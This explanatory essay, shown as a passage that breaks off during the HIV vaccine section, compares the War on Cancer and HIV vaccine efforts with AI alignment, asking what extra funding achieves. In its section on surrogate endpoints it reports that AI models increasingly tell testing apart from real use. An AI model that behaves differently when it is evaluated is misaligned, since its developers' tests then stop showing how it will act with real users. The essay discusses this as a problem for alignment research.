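# Cancer, HIV vaccines and Alzheimer's drugs: heavily funded problems that resisted decades of effort, and the parallel drawn for AI alignment

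## The argument and the terms it needs

In the late twentieth century, governments and drug companies put unusually large sums into three medical problems: cancer, on which the United States declared "war" in 1971; a vaccine against HIV, which researchers have sought since 1984; and drugs to stop Alzheimer's disease. All three efforts had talented scientists and political backing, and all three missed their stated goals by decades. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence fear the same could happen with AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Alignment could receive similar amounts of money and attract as many researchers, they warn, and still not be solved in time.

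Much more money for alignment research may soon be available. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued that pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. By comparison, Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014 across all its causes, which include global health and animal rights. No one knows how much of the new money will reach alignment research, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Early in 2026, when investors valued the company at about a quarter of its later price, people already disagreed about whether so much money would be good for the nonprofits receiving it, as Transformer's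 *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* described.

### The argument in outline

The argument has four steps.

1. Three fields received large and lasting support.
2. Each missed, by decades, the goal that its own leaders had announced.
3. The usual explanation is that researchers did not understand the mechanism. A mechanism is the chain of causes that produces a disease or a behaviour, known well enough to predict what an intervention will do.
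4. AI researchers are in the same position with alignment, so they should expect a similar result.

Steps 1 and 2 are documented. For example, neurologists and leaders of the then-new National Institute on Aging told Congress that with enough money they would soon find a cure for Alzheimer's (APM Reports, 2019).

Step 3 is an explanation of failure, and such explanations are easy to produce after the fact. At least one scientist apparently offered this one in advance. A reader commenting on the blog post *Scientific opposition to the war on cancer* (2010) recalls the memoir of James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In this account, Watson objected when the War on Cancer began that nobody understood the molecular and genetic roots of cancer, and that basic cell biology should therefore get most of the funds. This is weak evidence of what Watson said at the time, because it is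 a reader's memory of a memoir published decades later. Watson also wanted the money spent differently, which is not the same as thinking that it would do no good.

Step 4 likens AI alignment to medicine without a known mechanism. Developers do not write an AI model's behaviour line by line. They train a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, by repeatedly changing the weights in response to examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability" for the degree to which people can understand a model's inner workings, including why it produced a particular output. Where interpretability is low, a developer who sees bad behaviour can change the training and look again, but cannot predict what the change will do. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, adds that even if researchers do reduce the risk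 that AI systems develop dangerous goals of their own, it could be hard to know that they have.

### Three different conclusions about money

People who cite the medical cases draw at least three conclusions, often without separating them. Below, $P(m)$ is the probability that a field solves its problem by a given date if it receives funding $m$, and we compare a small budget $s$ with a large budget $L$.

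- Money does not guarantee a solution by the date: $P(L)$ is well below 1.
- Money adds little: $P(L) - P(s)$ is close to zero.
- Money does harm: $P(L) < P(s)$.

Suppose a tenfold budget raises a field's chance of succeeding by its target date from 10% to 40%. The field will still probably miss the date, and a historian will probably see an expensive failure, even though the money quadrupled the chance of success. A missed deadline is therefore good evidence that money doesn't guarantee success. Concluding that money adds little requires an estimate of $P(s)$, the chance of success had the field received less, and nobody observed what would have happened in that case.

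Supporting the claim of harm requires the same estimate, plus an explanation of how funding could make a field worse. The bioethicist Simon Kolstoe suggests that competitive grants tend to go to the researchers who argue best for their own approach, and that those researchers can become entrenched. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, suggests that researchers who pick easy problems have something to show and keep their grants, while those who pick hard problems make no progress and stop. Both explanations are plausible, but neither source measures the size of the effect.

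These conclusions would lead a donor to different decisions. A donor who believes only that funding doesn't guarantee success should still fund alignment research, but prepare for it to fail. One who believes that money adds little should spend it on something else, and one who believes that it does harm should want to keep it out of the field.

### From a disease model to a tested drug

An invented kidney disease and drug make the medical terms easier to follow. In the disease, a protein builds up and patients lose kidney function over about ten years. The drug, Palvenol, removes the protein. Whether it helps patients depends on the mechanism. If the protein poisons the kidney, removing it should help. If dying cells shed the protein, the disease continues after the protein is removed. If the protein starts damage that then continues without it, Palvenol would work only in people who do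 not yet feel ill.

The developers first test Palvenol in a disease model, meaning an animal, cell culture or other stand-in for human patients. Their model is a mouse with an added gene that makes it overproduce the protein. The drug clears the protein, and the mice live longer. The developers now know that Palvenol helps mice whose disease comes from that gene, but human patients may have fallen ill for some other reason.

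Trials in people come next, in three phases. The figures below come from *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research from the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Phase | Participants | Length | What developers want to learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | What dose people tolerate, and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Side effects, and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
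| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a specific group of patients | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. This rate is normal across medicine, so a long list of failed drugs does not by itself show that a field is stuck. If twenty unrelated drugs each had a 6.5% chance of success, all twenty would fail about one time in four. That calculation depends on the drugs being unrelated, since twenty drugs built on one mistaken theory will tend to fail together.

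An efficacy trial is a large randomised trial that tests whether a drug or vaccine works in people. It is usually phase 3, but some vaccine researchers label theirs phase 2b. In ordinary drug development, phase 2b is mainly used to find the best dose, according to RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*.

In Palvenol's phase 3 trial, a computer randomly assigns 2,000 patients, half to the drug and half to a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, severity and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The trial is also double-blind, which Emory Hope Clinic's *About Clinical Trials* defines as neither the patients nor the research team knowing who is taking what. Expectations then affect both groups equally, and any difference at the end comes from the drug or from chance.

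Say that after three years 200 of the 1,000 patients on placebo have lost their kidney function, against 150 of the 1,000 on Palvenol. Efficacy is the proportion of bad outcomes that the treatment prevents:

$$\text{efficacy} = 1 - \frac{\text{risk with treatment}}{\text{risk with placebo}} = 1 - \frac{0.15}{0.20} = 25\%$$

The formula for a vaccine is the same, with infections or cases of disease in place of kidney failure. If Palvenol did nothing, a gap this wide in either direction would occur in fewer than one trial in 200. With only 100 patients in each group, 20 failures against 15 would give the same efficacy, but chance would produce a gap at least that wide about four times in ten. This is why promising phase 2 results can be weak evidence that a treatment works.

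Even a large trial shows only whether this drug, at this dose, helped these patients over these three years. If Palvenol fails, the developers still have to work out whether the theory was wrong, the dose was too low or the patients' disease was too advanced.

### Surrogate endpoints

Three years is a long time to wait, and a slow disease may take much longer, so developers would like a quicker measurement. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines the relevant terms. A clinical outcome describes how a person feels, functions or survives. Investigators use a surrogate endpoint in place of a direct measure of that outcome because they expect it to predict the benefit. For Palvenol, the obvious surrogate is the amount of protein in the kidney, which a scan could show within months.

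Many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure reduces the risk of stroke, so a developer can now use blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke and run a smaller, faster trial. The FDA calls a surrogate with this kind of evidence "validated". A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but too little clinical data to be validated. It can support accelerated approval, which gets drugs to patients with serious diseases sooner, and regulators have required developers to run further trials afterwards to confirm the benefit. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency relied on a surrogate for 45% of the new drugs it approved between 2010 and 2012.

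If the protein Palvenol targets is debris, the drug will score perfectly on the scan and do nothing for patients. A poor understanding of the mechanism therefore misleads developers both when they choose the target and when they choose the measurement.

AI developers face a version of this when they test a model before release, because they use its behaviour in the test as a stand-in for its behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between testing and use. In medicine, the eventual check is whether patients live longer or function better. A trustworthy check on whether a proposed solution works is called ground truth, and one of the main disputes is whether alignment has such a check.

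### Age-adjusted death rates

A trial measures the effect of one drug, but people usually judge a whole national effort by death rates. The simplest of these, the crude death rate, is deaths divided by population, and it can mislead. Since most people with Palvenol's disease are old, the crude rate could rise in an ageing country even as every patient's prospects improved.

A worked example that the US National Center for Health Statistics published in 1995 compares two communities of 10,000 people each:

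| Age | A: population | A: deaths per 1,000 | B: population | B: deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–34 | 1,000 | 20 | 6,000 | 30 |
| 35–64 | 3,000 | 40 | 3,000 | 50 |
| 65 and over | 6,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Everyone (crude rate) | 10,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 40 |

Community B has a higher death rate at every age but a lower crude rate, because its people are younger. Age adjustment corrects for this by applying each community's rates to the same standard population. If the standard is the two communities combined, A's rate becomes 40 and B's becomes 50, the reverse of the crude figures. For US cancer statistics, CDC, the national public health agency, uses the 2000 American population as the standard, mostly divided into 19 age groups. The age-adjusted death rate is deaths per 100,000 people, corrected for changes in the age of the population. A fall in this rate doesn't by itself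 show why deaths fell, since both better drugs and anything that prevented the disease would lower it.

### Three meanings of "resisted"

This leaves the claim that a problem "resisted" decades of effort somewhat open to interpretation. Forty years ago, for example, the sponsors of the kidney programme might have promised a cure within ten years.

Perhaps no drug has ever beaten placebo, and there is no solution at all. Or Palvenol may have arrived thirty years late and prevented a quarter of kidney failures, a late and partial solution that would still matter a good deal to those patients. Or deaths may have halved because a water company, for unrelated reasons, removed a metal that turned out to cause the disease. The problem would then have largely disappeared through something nobody in the programme had planned.

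The programme missed its goal in every version, but the versions set quite different precedents for AI. A treatment that comes thirty years late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, but an equally late solution to alignment might help nobody if an AI system could do irreversible damage before then. An unplanned success is a reason for some hope, but also a reason to doubt that anyone can pick the right projects in advance.

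### What each kind of evidence can show

Programme histories show what leaders promised, what they spent and what followed, but they have no comparison country that spent less. Clinical trials do have a comparison group, so they can show whether a treatment works, though seldom why it failed. Comparisons with medical problems that researchers did solve can suggest which conditions matter, but they rely on a handful of selected cases. Statistical studies of research funding come closest to estimating what extra money achieves, but they mostly count papers, patents and drugs rather than breakthroughs by a deadline. Formal models show how more effort could fail to help under certain assumptions, not whether those assumptions hold. The analogy is only as good as the match between alignment and the features of medicine that made these problems hard.

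## The War on Cancer: what was promised, spent and achieved

On 23 December 1971, President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act. The act gave more money and independence to the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US government's main funder of cancer research. The public investment came to $1.6 billion, or almost $11 billion in 2021 dollars, according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. Neither the law nor Nixon's administration used the name "War on Cancer", according to a Nixon Library (2023) guide, but journalists already did, as in Newsweek's *The War on Cancer* (1971), published ten months before the signing.

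### How the Act came about

The campaign for the Act was largely the work of Mary Lasker, a philanthropist whose late husband had made his career in advertising. When her cook fell ill with cancer in 1943, Lasker was shocked at how little treatment had advanced since her childhood. She spent the next quarter of a century lobbying for research money, and complained on television in 1959 that the country spent less on cancer research than on chewing gum. The Institute of Cancer Research, reviewing a memoir by the later NCI director Vincent DeVita, retells a story in which Lasker spoke briefly with the politician Hubert Humphrey, who immediately phoned his staff and told them to pay a $100 million increase.

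By the late 1960s Lasker thought progress was too slow. On 9 December 1969, less than five months after the first Moon landing, her Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer ran a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." It quoted Sidney Farber, the Boston pathologist who had pioneered chemotherapy for childhood leukaemia. Farber believed a cure was very close, and said "we lack only the will and the kind of money and comprehensive planning" that had put a man on the Moon. In his 1971 State of the Union address, Nixon also compared the effort to cure cancer to the Moon landing, and to the development of the atom bomb.

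Farber had some grounds for optimism. Acute leukaemia had once killed every child who got it within weeks or months. By 1971, Newsweek reported, nine in ten went into remission with drugs and half were alive after five years. DeVita and his colleagues at NCI had then tried a similar approach on Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph glands. According to The New York Review of Books, they combined four drugs, adjusted the doses as they went, and achieved a cure rate so high that many outsiders did not believe it. Ned Sharpless, who directed NCI half a century later, suspects that antibiotics also raised expectations by bringing deadly infections under control so quickly.

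Nixon also had a political motive. Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible opponent in the 1972 election, was sponsoring the Conquest of Cancer Act. Richard Rettig, a political scientist who wrote a history of the legislation, told The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer policy, that Nixon got deeply involved because he feared Kennedy. Kennedy's bill would have taken NCI out of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most medical research. James Shannon, a former head of NIH, objected that "uncritical zealots" and publicists would then set the research agenda. Under the compromise that passed, NCI stayed inside NIH, but the president would appoint its director, who could send a budget request straight to the White House.

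### The promises and the scientists who objected

The Act set no date for a cure, but a few congressmen who supported it talked seriously about curing cancer by 4 July 1976, the country's bicentennial. Frank Rauscher, a virologist who became NCI's director in 1972, told Newsweek he thought it realistic to cut cancer mortality by a third by 1980 and, with more information, by two thirds by 2000.

It is unclear how many people believed in the 1976 date. In *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a set of statements by people who had run or created the programme, DeVita wrote that the date was too optimistic "and everyone knew that". But in the same collection, Nixon recalled high hopes of soon finding a complete cure. Sharpless also thinks many of those involved expected one within five to ten years.

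Some scientists said at the time that the comparison with the Moon landing was wrong. Sol Spiegelman, a geneticist at Columbia University, said an all-out effort against cancer would be like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. James Watson wanted most of the money to go to basic cell biology, if his later memoir is right. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, supported the Act but warned against glib promises. He wrote in 1971 that recent biology had given few answers about human cancer, though researchers could at last "formulate sensible questions" about it. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, many other leading scientists feared the campaign would draw attention away from other research.

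Arthur Upton, who directed NCI from 1977 to 1979, often had to explain why his programme had not kept pace with the Manhattan Project or Apollo. He used to answer that those were engineering efforts, with science advanced enough for managers to plan and schedule the whole mission, whereas nobody could predict which research a cure for cancer would need. This is probably the clearest statement of the distinction, and people who compare cancer with AI alignment rely on it heavily. But Upton was explaining a disappointment that had already happened. Spiegelman and Lederberg's statements from 1971 are better evidence because they made them before the results came in.

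Spiegelman and Lederberg doubted that anyone could plan a cure, but not that research was worth paying for. Spiegelman was testing leukaemia patients for signs of a virus in 1971, and Lederberg later chaired the panel that oversaw the cancer programme for the president.

### What nobody knew in 1971

Biologists in 1971 understood that a cancer cell is a normal cell that has lost control of its growth. They knew that radiation, some chemicals and, in animals, some viruses could cause this, but they did not know which genes were involved.

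The first answer came in 1976 from the laboratory of Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, who were studying a gene that a chicken virus uses to cause tumours. They found a close relative of the gene in the DNA of healthy birds, so the virus had apparently picked it up from a cell. Genes of this kind normally help to regulate growth. Biologists call one an oncogene when a mutation makes it overactive. Tumour suppressor genes hold back growth or cause damaged cells to die, and cancer becomes more likely when a cell loses them. Researchers found the best-known suppressor, p53, in 1979, according to the chronology in *Viral oncogenesis in cancer*, but took about ten more years to establish what it did.

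Also in 1976, the pathologist Peter Nowell proposed that tumours evolve. A tumour starts from one abnormal cell, whose descendants acquire further mutations, and the fastest-growing or hardiest of these take over. This process, called clonal evolution, helps explain why a drug can shrink a tumour dramatically and then stop working.

Suppose that a tumour contains a billion cells, which would make it about a cubic centimetre in size, and that one cell in ten million happens to have a mutation that protects it from a certain drug. About 100 cells will survive the treatment, and the tumour that grows back from them will be resistant from the start. Now add a second drug that works in an unrelated way, with the same odds of resistance. The expected number of cells that can survive both is

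$$10^{9} \times 10^{-7} \times 10^{-7} = 10^{-5}$$

so the combination would leave a survivor in only about one patient in 100,000. This is roughly the reasoning behind the drug combinations for childhood leukaemia and Hodgkin's disease. In most common adult cancers it works less well. A single change can protect a cell against several drugs at once, for instance by helping it pump them out, and then the probabilities no longer multiply. The drugs of 1971 also mainly killed cells that were dividing, and in many solid tumours few cells are dividing at any one time.

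Doctors already knew that cancer was many diseases, and Newsweek counted nearly 200 types. Geneticists later found that the problem was harder than that number suggests, because two patients with cancer of the same organ can have different mutations, and so can two cells in the same tumour. A drug designed for one mutation will help only patients who have it, and often only for a limited time.

### The search for cancer viruses

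The Special Virus Cancer Program was the part of the War on Cancer that most resembled Apollo. In the early 1950s Ludwik Gross showed that cell-free extracts from leukaemic mice could give other mice leukaemia. The likely cause was a virus, and other researchers soon found more cancer viruses in animals. Polio vaccines had just shown that identifying a virus could lead to a way of preventing the disease. In 1958 Congress gave NCI an extra $1 million for this work, and in 1964 it funded a special programme on leukaemia viruses, which NCI later widened to other cancers.

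Carl Baker helped to plan the research and later directed NCI. In *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, he says the virus programme aimed to find out whether viruses caused any human tumours and, if they did, whether vaccines could prevent them. NCI usually waited for scientists to propose projects and awarded grants to the best. For the virus programme, staff instead drew up an overall plan and contracted out its parts, including the supply of standard cell lines, virus stocks and laboratory animals.

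Researchers looked first at adenoviruses, which infect people and cause tumours in animals. Gary Kelloff, who joined the work in 1968, recalled in an NIH oral history that careful tests ruled them out and that, with no other candidate, the search moved to viruses that carry their genes as RNA. Researchers found it hard to see how an RNA virus could change a cell permanently, since a cell's own genes are DNA. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore separately found an enzyme, now called reverse transcriptase, that these viruses use to copy their RNA into DNA. Robert Gallo of NCI then reported a similar enzyme in the white blood cells of three leukaemia patients but not in people without cancer.

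George Todaro, also at NCI, soon raised doubts when he found the enzyme's activity in normal human tissue, and Temin told Newsweek that it would take "fantastic luck" for a useful treatment to follow soon. In the mid-1970s Gallo's group believed that it had a human leukaemia virus. Lasker, in an interview held by Columbia University Libraries (2006), looked forward to hearing whether it was a monkey virus. It turned out to be laboratory contamination with primate viruses.

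By then the programme was in trouble for other reasons. A committee led by the geneticist Norton Zinder spent a year reviewing it, and The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (1974) described the findings. In fiscal 1972 the programme had distributed $42 million, about a ninth of NCI's budget, through 131 contracts. The average contract was five times the size of the average NIH virology grant. Most contract reviewers held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. NCI renewed contracts almost automatically, which Zinder's committee thought partly explained the poor quality of some of the research. The programme seemed "to have become an end in itself", and Zinder's committee wanted every contract to end within three years, with the money open to competition.

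Simon Kolstoe's suggestion that funding can entrench its recipients fits this case well. But the Zinder committee thought viruses probably caused some human cancers, and it considered the amount of money appropriate. An outside review in 1974 would therefore have caught the bad management but not the mistaken bet on RNA viruses.

The programme failed to identify any candidate viruses for human cancer, according to *Evidences Suggesting Involvement of Viruses in Oral Squamous Cell Carcinoma*. In 1980, however, Gallo's group found HTLV-1, a virus that causes a rare human leukaemia. In 1983 Harald zur Hausen's group in Germany identified two types of human papillomavirus (HPV) in cervical cancer. HPV is a DNA virus, so the American programme had spent its last years mostly looking at the wrong kind. Vaccination against HPV can now virtually eliminate cervical cancer, according to *Cancer statistics,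 2026*, the American Cancer Society's annual statistical report (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026). The programme's original aim, to find a human cancer virus and prevent the cancer with a vaccine, was achievable, but the crucial discovery came from outside the programme.

The programme did produce knowledge and tools. Vogt (2026) recounts in *Cancer Genes* that Bishop and Varmus found the first cellular oncogene by studying a chicken RNA virus, and that research on related viruses in mammals led to several oncogenes that became targets for successful drugs. Fan (2011), in *Cell Transformation by RNA Viruses*, also credits tumour viruses with helping to reveal tumour suppressors and the signalling pathways that control growth. When AIDS appeared, laboratories already had the methods to identify HIV, which belongs to the same family of viruses. Even Watson defended the programme, telling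 DeVita in 1982 that its reputation as a failure was an "unfair public misconception".

Baker and DeVita had both helped run the institute, so they had reason to stress the benefits. Tumour virus research also had other funders, and the sources don't show how many of these discoveries depended on the special programme's contracts.

### The money

NCI's budget was $227 million in 1971, $1 billion in 1980 and $6.01 billion in 2019, and totalled about $137.8 billion over the whole period. The yearly figures come from a study by Tyler Kratzer and colleagues, as summarised in The ASCO Post's *Research Letter Examines Changes in Cancer Mortality*. The Cancer Letter gives a lower figure for 1971, $149 million, and Benno Schmidt, who chaired the President's Cancer Panel, gave $181 million for 1970. The discrepancy hardly matters over fifty years, but it affects estimates of how sharply spending rose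 in the first few.

The budget's 25-fold increase between 1971 and 2019 was about fourfold in real terms, because consumer prices rose more than sixfold. The budget reached $6.56 billion in 2021 and about $7.2 billion in 2024. These figures exclude spending by drug companies, charities and other governments. Siegel and colleagues warn of proposed federal cuts.

NCI put most of the money into understanding how cells grow, divide and become cancerous, rather than into a crash programme for a cure. Jonathan Rhoads, who chaired its advisory board from 1972 to 1979, wrote that many people had feared endless hit-or-miss drug trials. At one point in the 1980s, according to DeVita, NCI had a quarter of the NIH budget but paid for half of the molecular biology research in the United States. To a large extent, then, the War on Cancer funded the basic research Watson had asked for. The programme still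 took decades to affect death rates, so it is a poor example of money failing because managers ignored basic science.

### The death rates

Newsweek expected about 330,000 Americans to die of cancer in 1971. In 2023, 613,352 did, but the population was much larger and older. The age-adjusted death rate rose by about 0.5% a year from 1975 to 1991, fell by 1% a year over the next decade, and has fallen by 1.5% a year since 2001. By 2023 it was 34% below the 1991 peak, according to the American Cancer Society (2026).

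Measured from 1971, when Nixon signed the Act, the fall is only about 29%, because the rate was about 7% higher in 1991 than in 1971. Rauscher's first target, a cut of one third by 1980, had still not been met in 2023. In 2000, when the rate was supposed to be two thirds lower, it was within a few per cent of its 1971 level. NCI set another goal in 1983, to halve cancer mortality by 2000, but the published trends imply that it fell by about 5%.

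The average combines very different results for different cancers. In the table below, the changes in death rates come from Kratzer and colleagues, and the survival figures from Siegel and colleagues. Five-year relative survival compares cancer patients' survival over five years with that of similar people in the general population, which adjusts for deaths from other causes.

| Cancer | Death rate, 1971 to 2019 | Five-year survival, 1975–77 | Five-year survival, 2015–21 |
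|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach | −72% | 15% | 38% |
| Cervix | −69% | 69% | 68% |
| Colon and rectum | −56% | 50% | 65% |
| Breast (women) | −39% | 75% | 92% |
| Prostate | −39% | 68% | 98% |
| Leukaemia | −31% | 34% | 68% |
| Lung | −13% | 12% | 28% |
| Pancreas | +3% | 3% | 13% |
| Brain | +8% | 23% | 33% |
| All cancers | −27% | 49% | 70% |

The death rate from cervical cancer fell by more than two thirds, yet a woman with the disease is no more likely to survive five years than in the 1970s. Most of the improvement came from the Pap smear, which lets doctors find abnormal cells and remove them before they become cancer. The test was already in wide use before the Act. The death rate from stomach cancer fell the most of any in the table, and it had already been falling for decades by 1971, in the United States and elsewhere. Epidemiologists mainly credit refrigeration, less salted and smoked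 food, and fewer infections with a stomach bacterium, none of which was planned as a cancer programme.

In pancreatic cancer, by contrast, survival has risen from 3% to 13%, but the death rate is slightly higher than in 1971. Doctors now find some of these tumours earlier, including less aggressive kinds, which raises survival figures whether or not patients live longer.

Drugs have had their clearest success in children. About nine in ten children with the most common type of leukaemia now survive at least five years. The leukaemia row combines children with adults, who account for most of the deaths. Newsweek expected 4,000 children to die of cancer in 1971. In 2023 cancer killed 1,829 Americans under 20, although the two counts may not cover the same ages.

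Lung cancer contributes most to the total because it kills more Americans than colorectal and pancreatic cancer combined. In 2019 its death rate was 44% below its peak but only 13% below its 1971 level, because it had risen so much after 1971.

### Smoking, screening and treatment

The American Cancer Society credits the overall decline to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The most direct estimate of their relative contributions comes from a 2024 modelling study by Katrina Goddard and colleagues at NCI. They estimated that prevention, screening and treatment together averted 5.94 million deaths from five cancers (breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate) between 1975 and 2020. Prevention and screening accounted for about 80% of these averted deaths. Reduced smoking alone averted about 3.45 million lung cancer deaths.

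The share credited to treatment would probably be higher for some cancers the study left out, such as leukaemia and melanoma. The models also stop at 2020, and several important drugs are recent. Melanoma deaths fell by nearly 6% a year between 2013 and 2017, after new drugs arrived for melanoma that had spread, even though new cases were rising. Lung cancer deaths are now falling faster than new cases, which suggests that treatment and earlier detection are adding to the effect of less smoking. Breast cancer deaths have fallen by 44% since 1989, and Siegel and colleagues cite a study that attributes three quarters of this to treatment and the rest to screening.

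Still, less smoking appears to be the largest single cause of the decline. The share of Americans who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023. Epidemiologists had established the link between smoking and lung cancer well before 1971, without knowing about oncogenes, and the response was mostly taxes, public warnings and smoke-free laws. A society can therefore prevent much of a disease without understanding its mechanism in detail, if it finds a cause it can remove.

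### The dispute over whether the war was won

The best-known critic was John Bailar, a biostatistician who had worked at NCI. In 1986 he and Elaine Smith published *Progress Against Cancer?* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They argued that the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined was the best single measure of progress, and that by this measure the country was losing the war. They wanted research to shift from treatment to prevention.

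Defenders of the programme preferred to cite survival rates, which had improved. Nixon did so in 1991, as did several former NCI leaders. Bailar's choice of measure was better, because survival rates can rise even if nobody lives longer. A man whose prostate cancer will kill him at 75 counts as dying within five years if doctors find it at 72, when he has symptoms. If a blood test finds it at 68, he counts as a five-year survivor but still dies at 75. Screening also finds slow tumours that would never have killed anyone, and each of these raises the survival rate. Wide use of a blood test for prostate cancer in the early 1990s is one reason the survival rate for that cancer looks almost perfect.

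DeVita, who ran NCI from 1980 to 1988, had a stronger argument about timing. New treatments take years to spread from research hospitals to ordinary ones, so he expected national death rates to respond late. In 1991, the year the death rate peaked, he wrote that the effect was becoming visible, mainly citing colorectal and breast cancer. Bailar and Heather Gornik returned to the subject in 1997 with *Cancer Undefeated*, which found that the death rate in 1994 was still 6% higher than in 1970. They acknowledged a 1% fall since 1991, but thought new treatments had been largely disappointing and again called for prevention.

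DeVita has proved partly right. The decline continued and steepened, and treatment seems to deserve most of the credit in breast cancer. But Bailar was right that the largest gains would come from prevention, and NCI's own record on prevention also supports him. In November 1973, its advisory board passed a resolution naming cigarettes as a prime factor in the rise of lung cancer and sent it to the White House, which lost or overlooked it. Kaluzny and O'Brien (2020), in *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey*, report that the institute's later effort to carry out its goals for 2000 was too small to greatly affect smoking rates.

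Part of this disagreement was about what counted as "prevention". DeVita recalled telling Congress that NCI already supported a lot of basic research in prevention, and that "it was called molecular biology". Peter Greenwald, whom DeVita had put in charge of cancer control, thought that research on causes was important, but that it counted as prevention only if someone intervened to lower the number of cases.

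The journalist Clifton Leaf argued, first in Fortune in 2004 and then in a book, that cancer research had become averse to risk and less open to new people and ideas (a review on Pharmaceutical Intelligence summarises his view). Lederberg had similarly written in 1991 that investigators did not dare to submit their most creative ideas. Both may well be right, but neither shows how much faster a bolder field would have progressed, and the oncogene discoveries came out of the system they criticised.

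Ahmedin Jemal of the American Cancer Society and Otis Brawley, its former chief medical officer, defend the research and put more of the blame on how unevenly patients benefit from it. There is good evidence for this. Kratzer, Jemal and colleagues found that cancer mortality was higher in 2019 than in 1971 in 845 of 2,930 US counties, mostly in the South, although in most of those counties the numbers were too small to rule out chance. Today's cancer death rate is about 180 per 100,000 in Kentucky and 122 in Utah, though both states have access to the same discoveries. Smoking explains much of that gap, and access to care some of the rest. One study cited by Siegel and colleagues estimated that giving Black Americans the same quality of colorectal screening as white Americans would remove two thirds of the difference in their death rates from colorectal cancer. Preventing deaths like these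 probably doesn't depend on more laboratory research.

### What would have happened without the Act

Everyone in this dispute argues from national death rates, which cannot show what the Act achieved. The rates of the 1970s and 1980s largely reflected causes that predated it. Lung cancer, for example, usually develops decades after a person starts smoking, so no research programme begun in 1971 could have prevented the deaths from earlier smoking. It would be unfair to blame the Act for the rise in death rates or to give it all the credit for the fall, much of which came from people giving up smoking, a trend that began before 1971.

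The American Cancer Society's estimate that the decline has averted 4.8 million deaths since 1991 does not measure the Act's effect. Siegel and colleagues apply the death rates for each age and sex in the peak year to the population of every later year, then subtract the deaths that actually occurred. The result is how many more people would have died if rates had stayed at their peak. Without the Act, rates might have continued to rise, or they might have fallen anyway as smoking declined. The calculation also includes every cause of the improvement, regardless of who funded it.

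No other country can serve as a comparison either. Cancer death rates also fell in other rich countries, but their doctors used American research, just as American doctors now use vaccines that depend on a German discovery. It is hard even to tell how much of the funding was due to the Act. NCI's budget was already growing in 1971, and the advances against Hodgkin's disease and childhood leukaemia that had inspired the Act came mostly before it, as Rhoads acknowledged. If Congress had voted the bill down, NCI would probably have received smaller increases, and charities or drug companies might have made up part of the difference.

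Nobody knows whether the extra money brought the later drugs forward by two years or twenty. To find out, researchers would need to compare outcomes in cases where funding rose or fell for reasons unrelated to scientific promise.

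## The search for an HIV vaccine and its efficacy trials

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV, which a French group had described the year before. She added, "We hope to have such a vaccine ready for testing in about two years." The quotation comes from the statement that McGinnis (1984), a senior department official, sent to colleagues. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a government paper of the same day, gives the same forecast.

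People often misquote Heckler as promising a finished vaccine within two years, an error that dates from the announcement itself. NZPA-Reuter's *Researchers claim A.I.D.S. breakthrough* reported that a vaccine "might be developed within two years". Even the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* describes Heckler as hoping that one could be "produced" by then.

Heckler's actual forecast was off by only about a year, since researchers have been testing HIV vaccines in people since 1987, according to *Advances in HIV-1 Vaccine Development*. In a later interview quoted on a National History Day site, however, she said that the two-year estimate had come from Robert Gallo and was "totally incorrect".

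In May 1997 President Bill Clinton called for an AIDS vaccine within ten years and, like Nixon in 1971, invoked the Moon landing. The field missed that deadline, and Bull and Burnett noted in *Engineering Antibody Evolution* (2026) that there was still no licensed vaccine in October 2026.

### Why the usual recipe fails

Most vaccines expose the immune system to a harmless version of a virus, or a piece of one, so that the body has antibodies ready before a real infection. An antibody is a protein that sticks to one particular shape, and it "neutralises" a virus if it stops it from entering cells. Developers of a measles vaccine knew that this could work because people who survive measles clear the virus and almost never catch it again, so the vaccine only had to reproduce that natural immunity.

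In 1984 a team at Duke University began with the approach that had worked for hepatitis B, according to INDY Week. Its vaccines looked promising against strains grown in the laboratory but failed against the strains circulating in people.

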